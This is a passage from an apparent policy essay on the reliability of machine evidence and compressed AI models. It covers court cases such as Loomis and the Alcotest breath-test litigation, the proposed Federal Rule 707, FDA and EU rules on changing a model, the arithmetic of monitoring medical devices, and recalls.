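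In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the software had calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, partly because he could check the answers that went into the score. Checking the answers is a weak safeguard when how much each one counts is secret. Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who had been refused parole, discovered that an official had given a wrong answer on his COMPAS form, but he could not find out how much it had raised his score.

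The Wisconsin court required sentencing reports with a COMPAS score to warn judges that:

- the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors;
- the score describes groups of offenders and cannot identify a particular person as high-risk;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study to validate it in Wisconsin;
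- its purpose was to help prison and probation authorities, not to set sentences.

A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that these warnings would probably not make judges much more skeptical, because they do not indicate how serious the problems are. A judge who reads that a score of 8 out of 10 may be too high for a Black defendant does not know whether to treat it as a 7 or a 4. The New Jersey court, by contrast, gave trial courts a worksheet for recalculating the result. In a separate opinion in *Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that her court did not understand COMPAS well enough. The court had turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief.

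Outsiders can measure a secret tool's error rates if they have enough of its scores. ProPublica did this in 2016 with COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true when the groups' rearrest rates differ. But a defendant can't use either finding to check his own score for errors.

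A court can let experts examine a company's code and order them to keep it confidential, so protecting the product does not justify complete secrecy. A readable rule like the one Rudin describes avoids the problem.

### The proposed federal rule on machine evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires experts to show that their opinions rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The rule does not clearly apply when a police officer repeats what a device reported. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have required a party offering machine-generated evidence without an expert to meet the same reliability standards. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

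The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that the proposal "did not survive its public comment period" (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving the judiciary's AI project. Federal courts therefore have no special rule for such evidence in late 2026, and according to Bellin, the states have not agreed on a solution either.

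The main argument for Rule 707 was that a party should not be able to avoid a reliability test by offering machine output without an expert witness. Under the rule, a defendant identified by facial recognition could have demanded evidence that the software worked on pictures of that quality. According to Law360, objections to the judiciary's efforts include the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Some critics of the draft also feared that it would encourage parties to offer machine output without an expert.

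The exemption would also have caused disputes. The Alcotest breath tester contained a correction that expert reviewers missed, even though a breath tester looks like a simple instrument. A better test would be whether the defense can reproduce the result from the recorded readings by a published method.

Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from testifying about what another person told them. He points out that no rule directly prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If AI statements counted as hearsay, a court would exclude them unless they fit an exception. Judges already know the hearsay system, which is an advantage over a new rule. But one exception covers routine business records, and the New Jersey court used it to admit calibration documents. If judges applied it to a device's routine output,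 they might admit a match without asking how often the device is wrong.

### AI in the court's own work

Most court policies on AI concern generative tools, which write text. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance, issued in July 2025, lets courts use AI but cautions them against delegating core judicial work, such as deciding cases. California required every state court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy by December 2025. The policy must protect confidential information and make users check the output. Guidance in England and Wales holds judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name and advises them against using AI for legal analysis.

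Courts should tell the parties when AI has summarized their evidence and let them see the summary, because court staff may not follow the court's own review policy. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained serious errors. The judges had withdrawn the orders and said that the drafts had skipped the usual review. The lawyers in those cases noticed the errors because the orders were public. They would have had less chance of spotting a mistake in a private summary that a judge read before a hearing.

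Courts have published few error rates for language models or speech recognition that run inside the courthouse. Kerala's High Court in India told trial courts to use a speech-to-text tool called Adalat AI for witness statements from November 2025. Before relying on such a tool, a court should measure its errors on recordings from its own hearings, especially since compression can widen the gap in error rates between groups of speakers.

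Human transcripts are an imperfect standard too. In a 2019 experiment, 27 Philadelphia court reporters transcribed recordings of Black speakers using African American English and got about 83% of the words right. A court that replaces its reporters with software should check both human and software transcripts against the recording, and keep the recording for as long as anyone can appeal.

### When the validation study describes another version

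The 2008 New Jersey ruling covered one model of the Alcotest, and the court declined to comment on others. When the State introduced a successor, the Alcotest 9510, defendants in nine cases challenged its reliability, according to New Jersey Courts' *Notice and Order Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (2025). The court appointed a judge to examine the device in 2023 but dismissed the case in December 2025. Prosecutions that rely on the 9510's readings can now go ahead, according to the *Attorney General memo to Prosecutions for DWI Alcotest 9510 machines* (2026).

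Compression is harder to notice than the switch to the 9510, which was visibly a new device, because a supplier can shrink a model and sell it under the same name. An expert may then cite a validation study of the original model in court, even though the compressed version produced the evidence. The two versions can give different results for the same defendant, as they did in Kamal and Talbert's tests.

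The version number also doesn't identify a compressed model precisely enough, because two conversions of the same original can give different answers, as Rane found. The device should therefore log a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. The log should also record the chip, the software that ran the model and the threshold. The supplier has to keep a copy of the file, because an update may erase the one on the device.

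With those records, an expert can run both the original and the compressed model on the defendant's photograph or recording. If the models disagree, the court should not admit the compressed model's output as evidence against the defendant unless the prosecution can show why it is the more reliable of the two. If they agree, compression probably did not cause the result, but both models may still be wrong. The expert should then repeat the test with small changes, such as a slightly different crop of the photograph, to see whether the result depends on them.

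The prosecution should also have to produce error rates for the compressed version under similar conditions. If the supplier has tested only the original, or can no longer identify the file that was on the device, the court has no measured error rate for the version that produced the output and should exclude that output.

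## Approving changes, monitoring devices and reversing past decisions

A regulator has to decide whether permission to sell the original model also covers a compressed version. In the US and the EU, this depends mainly on whether the change could affect patients.

### Is the compressed model a new product?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medical AI through a process called 510(k), in which the supplier shows that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. When the supplier later changes the software, it first decides for itself whether it needs a new 510(k), using FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). A change that only strengthens security, or returns the device to its cleared specification, usually doesn't need one, according to RAPS's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on 510(k) Device Modifications*, which describes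 the 2016 draft. The supplier probably needs a new 510(k) if the change could create a hazardous situation, call for a new safeguard or affect how the device works clinically. The consultancy RegDesk's summary of the guidance also says that a change affecting clinical performance requires one.

A supplier that expects to compress its model can ask the FDA for permission in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, it describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the supplier can make those changes without a new application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. This does not apply to changes that fall outside the plan or fail its tests. The FDA reissued its guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a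 Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

The EU has two separate tests for changes. The test under its medical device rules is broadly whether the change could affect the device's safety or performance. If so, the supplier has to involve its notified body, an organization that a government has authorized to assess products. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

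*MDCG 2025-6*, OpenRegulatory's guide to the EU's official answers on how the AI Act and the medical device rules fit together, notes that a change can be substantial under only one of them. It also describes an exception for systems that keep learning, which lets suppliers have future changes assessed at the start. Converting a model to 8 bits is not learning, but the definition of a substantial change covers only unforeseen changes, so a supplier should be able to plan for compression in much the same way. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to medical devices until August 2028, so in late 2026 these devices face only the medical device test.

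Suppose a supplier has approval for a 16-bit model that finds collapsed lungs, which can be fatal, on chest X-rays, and wants to reissue it at 8 bits inside a portable scanner. The supplier tests both versions on X-rays of 2,000 patients with a collapsed lung. The original detects 1,800 of them. Sensitivity falls only from 90.0% to 89.6% with the 8-bit version, even though it misses 30 patients whom the original detected, because it also detects 22 whom the original missed.

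| Rule | Does the 8-bit version need a new review? |
|---|---|
| FDA, without a plan | Probably, because the new misses could cause serious harm |
| FDA, with a plan that allows a loss of up to 1 point | Yes, because the 95% confidence interval for the loss reaches 1.1 points |
| EU medical device rules | Probably, because performance may have changed |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Not if the first assessment covered the conversion and the results meet its limits; otherwise probably |

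The portable scanner is a second change, and the supplier would need new evidence for it even if compression had changed nothing, because portable X-rays often show patients lying in bed and can be of poorer quality. A hospital that compresses an approved model itself may also become the legal supplier under the AI Act, with all of a supplier's duties.

In the United States, the company first decides for itself whether a change is minor, and it saves time and money by saying so. The FDA could remove much of the doubt about these judgments by asking suppliers that change a model's numerical precision to report how many of its decisions come out differently.

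Problems with approved AI devices often appear early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of them were involved in 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorization, according to MedTech Dive. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, and Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found a similar link among 903 devices. Neither result proves that a lack of trials leads to recalls, since companies that run trials may also build better devices. But a compressed model that nobody has tested separately also lacks validation, so a hospital should monitor it as closely as a new device.

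### How long it takes to notice a problem

Suppose a device's error rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 1,000 patients. The number of cases needed to notice is roughly

*n* = (1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)))² / (*q* − *p*)²,

where *p* is the old error rate and *q* the new one. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The result is about 8,000 cases with known outcomes. A clinic that sees 20 patients a day would need 400 days to collect them.

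In those 8,000 cases, the clinic would expect 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If it raises an alarm at 13 errors, it will detect the doubling 81% of the time and raise a false alarm about 6% of the time, slightly more often than the formula predicts.

Fifty such clinics that pool their results would collect 8,000 cases in eight days. But pooling helps only if the clinics share the problem. If the error rate doubles at just one of the 50, the pooled rate rises from 1 to 1.02 per 1,000, and detecting that increase would take about 15.5 million cases, or more than 40 years. The supplier should therefore also compare groups of devices that are likely to fail together, such as those with the same chip or software version.

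These figures assume that the clinic learns at once whether the device was right. A patient whom a retinal camera wrongly clears may not return for a year. If outcomes take that long, the 50 clinics will notice the doubling after about 373 days, by which time it will have caused about 370 extra errors. Other outcomes never become known, as when a wanted person passes a camera unnoticed or a defendant stays in jail.

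Random audits would detect the doubling sooner. Suppose a specialist re-examines one in ten images from the 50 clinics, including images of patients the device cleared. That is 100 images a day, or five hours of work at three minutes each. Detection would take 80 days, by which time the device would have made about 80 extra errors instead of 370. This estimate assumes that the specialist recognizes the device's errors, so some images may need a second specialist.

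The sample of cases to audit has to be random because complaints and obvious failures are not typical cases. A clinic can still audit a larger share of doubtful cases if it adjusts the results to account for this. For example, if it audits every doubtful case and one in ten of the others, chosen at random, it should count each error found among the others as ten.

The referral rate can give an even earlier warning, because referrals are common and the clinic knows about them immediately. The table compares these methods.

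| What changes | How the clinic finds out | Cases needed | One clinic | 50 clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 | Learns every outcome at once | 8,000 | 400 days | 8 days |
| Errors rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 | Audits one case in ten | 8,000 audited | 11 years | 80 days |
| Errors rise from 1 to 10 per 1,000 | Audits one case in ten | 300 audited | 150 days | 3 days |
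| Referrals fall from 10% to 5% | Counts referrals | 180 | 9 days | Less than a day |

The formula is unreliable for numbers as small as those in the third row, so that row uses an exact calculation with an alarm at two errors. A single clinic can detect a serious failure through audits, but it needs other clinics' data to notice a doubling of rare errors.

A steady referral rate does not show that a device is safe. One more missed patient per 1,000 would lower a 10% referral rate only to 9.9%. The rate can also change because the patients have changed, for example after a campaign brings in younger people. The clinic should also track unusable images, abstentions, average confidence and how often reviewers overrule the device.

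Frequent checks produce false alarms. A clinic that tests each month's new data, with a 5% false alarm rate per test, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An alarm should normally prompt a larger audit before anyone withdraws the device, unless patients are in immediate danger.

### Watching a device that is offline

An offline device has to keep its own log and upload it when it next connects. Each entry needs the time, the software version, the output and what the staff did with it. The supplier should expect the log by a certain date and follow up if it doesn't arrive. A device that has crashed, or that staff no longer trust, also sends nothing, so leaving out devices that send no logs makes the devices look more reliable overall than they are.

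The device can also test itself offline. The supplier stores 200 images on it, along with the approved version's outputs for them, and the device runs the images again every week. At a twentieth of a second per image, this takes ten seconds. If an output that should be identical differs, something in the software or hardware has changed. Nobody needs to know the correct diagnosis to detect this. The test cannot detect a scratched lens or a new kind of patient, because it uses stored images instead of new ones from the camera. A nurse can check the lens by photographing a printed test card.

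Regulators are still deciding what monitoring to require for newer kinds of AI. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are in use.

### Updates and rollback

A supplier with 1,000 scanners should update them in stages. It could begin with 20 scanners for two weeks, which gives 5,600 cases if each scanner is used on 20 patients a day. That is enough to detect gross failures or a large change in the referral rate, but not a doubling of rare errors, even if every outcome were known. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the update reaches the other scanners.

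Each scanner should keep the previous model so that staff can return to it, a step called rollback. Rollback must also restore the thresholds used with that model. It is harder on small hardware because storage is limited. Two 8-bit versions of a model with 7 billion weights take up about 14 GB, and a tiny sensor chip may have no room for a second model. In that case, the supplier needs a way to reinstall the old version on site, and the clinic needs a procedure for working without the device.

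Offline scanners will miss both updates and rollbacks, so two clinics may run different versions for some weeks. The supplier could lock a scanner until it connects, but leaving a clinic without a working scanner can be more dangerous than letting it use an outdated model.

The Philips Lumify is a handheld ultrasound probe that plugs into a phone or tablet. A software fault could make its app fail to recognize a probe that the user had already registered. The app then blocked scanning until the user registered the probe again, which required a network connection, according to Newsroom America's *FDA Early Alert* (2026). Crews in ambulances and aircraft are especially likely to have no signal. By 29 September 2026, Philips had reported eight serious injuries and four deaths associated with the problem. These reports do not prove that the blocked scans caused the deaths. But a supplier that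 needs to disable a faulty AI feature should leave the basic scanner working, and should warn users before they need to scan a patient.

### Recalls and incident reports

Several glucose monitors, which measure blood sugar, had software recalls in 2026. A wrong or late reading can lead someone to take too much insulin. According to *Dexcom, Inc. recalls Brand Name* (2026), It's Recalled's copy of an FDA report, a Dexcom phone app contained a low-priority file check that could block a more important task. In its entry on a related app, the FDA warned that users could miss dangerously low blood sugar or choose treatment based on outdated readings. The FDA attributed that fault to software design, but such faults are to be expected when several tasks compete for one small processor.

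A fault in the StatStrip, a hospital glucose meter made by Nova Biomedical, could put a reading in the wrong patient's record. When a nurse scanned a patient's barcode, the previous patient's details could stay on the screen, according to FDA's *Nova Biomedical® Announces Global Medical Device Correction for StatStrip® Glucose Hospital Meter* (2026). If the nurse accepted them, a doctor might give insulin based on another patient's blood sugar. Nova began the correction on 24 July 2026 and announced it publicly 73 days later, on 5 October. On 30 October the FDA was still telling hospitals to switch to another meter if they had one, because the software update was not ready, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). The agency put the recall in its most serious class.

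The FDA linked a software problem in another meter, the True Metrix, to one death and 114 serious injuries as of 16 January 2026, according to Awesome Capital's *Find Alternative to Glucometer Linked With 114 Injuries* (2026). The agency still advised people to keep using the meter until they had an alternative, because not testing could also be dangerous. There is no evidence that compressed AI caused any of these faults.

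Recalls work only if users hear about them. In July 2026 the Chinese company BMC Medical told the FDA after the fact about a recall of 20,160 breathing machines with faulty built-in software. The company had not told customers about the correction, according to the FDA's *BMC Medical Co., Ltd. Recalls Luna G3 APAP (Model LG3600)* (2026).

Incident reports can show that a device has a problem but not how often the problem occurs. Acclarent, a medical device company, added AI to a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on the market for about three years. The FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after it, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The AI may have made the system worse, but surgeons may also have used the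 system more often or reported more problems. To tell these explanations apart, the FDA would need to know how many operations used each version.

A useful report should therefore identify the exact model file, state how many cases it had processed, and include the original image or recording. Police forces and courts should report false matches and wrong transcripts in the same way, including errors caught in time. In Baltimore County, for example, the security team that canceled the gun alert had found an error worth reporting before the police arrived.

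### Reopening 27,000 breath-test cases

Correcting a device's software does not help people the device has already harmed. Massachusetts faced this problem after years of using the Alcotest 9510 for breath tests. The device was the successor to the model whose code experts examined in New Jersey. The state police's Office of Alcohol Testing had to certify each device every year but had no written procedure for doing so until September 2014, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Lindsey A. Hallinan* (2023). In 2017 a judge found that the device could give reliable results, but that the office's certification before September 2014 had not been reliable.

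The judge had ordered the office to hand over all its certification worksheets. It produced 1,976, of which only 11 recorded a failed calibration. It intentionally withheld another 432 that recorded failures. The defense saw a failure rate of 0.6%, but the rate was 18% with the withheld worksheets included. The office's supervisor considered the failures irrelevant because no device went into use until it had passed. But a defense lawyer could have used them to question whether a device that had failed once would stay accurate. A hearing on a single case and a public records request revealed the missing worksheets in August 2017.

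The state identified the affected people from court records and notified about 27,000 of them. Lawyers quoted in *SJC takes up lingering questions on ‘unreliable’ breath tests* argued that the notices would be worthless unless the courts also offered a remedy.

In April 2023 the state's highest court ruled that anyone convicted with the help of an Alcotest 9510 result from June 2011 to 18 April 2019 no longer has to prove serious government misconduct. The result is also inadmissible at any new trial. *Breath Test Litigation Update* (Silvia, 2023) explains that someone who pleaded guilty still has to show a reasonable probability that they would not have done so if they had known about the misconduct. The court refused to dismiss all the cases, because prosecutors can also prove drunk driving with police observations, sobriety tests or a driver's own statements. The figure of 27,000 is therefore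 the number of people notified rather than the number of convictions reversed.

Lindsay Hallinan, who brought the case, had a reading of 0.23%, almost three times the legal limit. Her lawyer told her in 2013 that the result made her case unwinnable, so she admitted to the facts and lost her license for two years. The court found that she could withdraw the admission. But her original sentence had been unlawfully lenient for a second offense, and a new conviction could bring at least 30 days in custody. More than nine years after the test, the court therefore let her choose whether to drop her request. For other defendants whose original sentence was legal, it ruled that a new sentence could not be harsher.

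Requiring each defendant to file a motion leaves much of the work to people who may have moved, may have lost their papers or may be unable to afford a lawyer. A state that caused the problem should review the cases itself and tell each person the result.

Good logs would make such a review much easier for a compressed model. Suppose a clinic discovers that a faulty version screened 40,000 patients. If it has kept the images, it can run them through the corrected model. If the two versions disagree on 1%, a specialist can re-examine those 400 patients' images in 20 hours, instead of spending 2,000 hours on all 40,000. The clinic should also check a random sample of the rest, since both versions may have made the same mistake. It should call the patients in the greatest danger first, without waiting for the review to finish.

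An organization can't recheck a past decision based on images if the device has deleted them. Deletion protects the privacy of people who pass a police camera without triggering an alert, and most of them have nothing to correct. When a decision leads to an arrest or denies treatment, the organization should keep the input for at least as long as the person can challenge the result.

### Harms that no remedy reaches

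Massachusetts can credit a suspension already served against a new one, but it cannot give back the two years lost by a driver it should never have suspended. Lost sight and months spent in jail cannot be restored either.

Some people will never get even an apology, because nobody knows that the device harmed them. They include patients who died before anyone looked for the error and suspects who never learned that police had used face recognition. Silvia, a former lead prosecution lawyer in the breath-test litigation, doubts that the Massachusetts office's problems began only in 2011. The 2023 ruling does not cover drivers who took the test on the older Alcotest before 2011.
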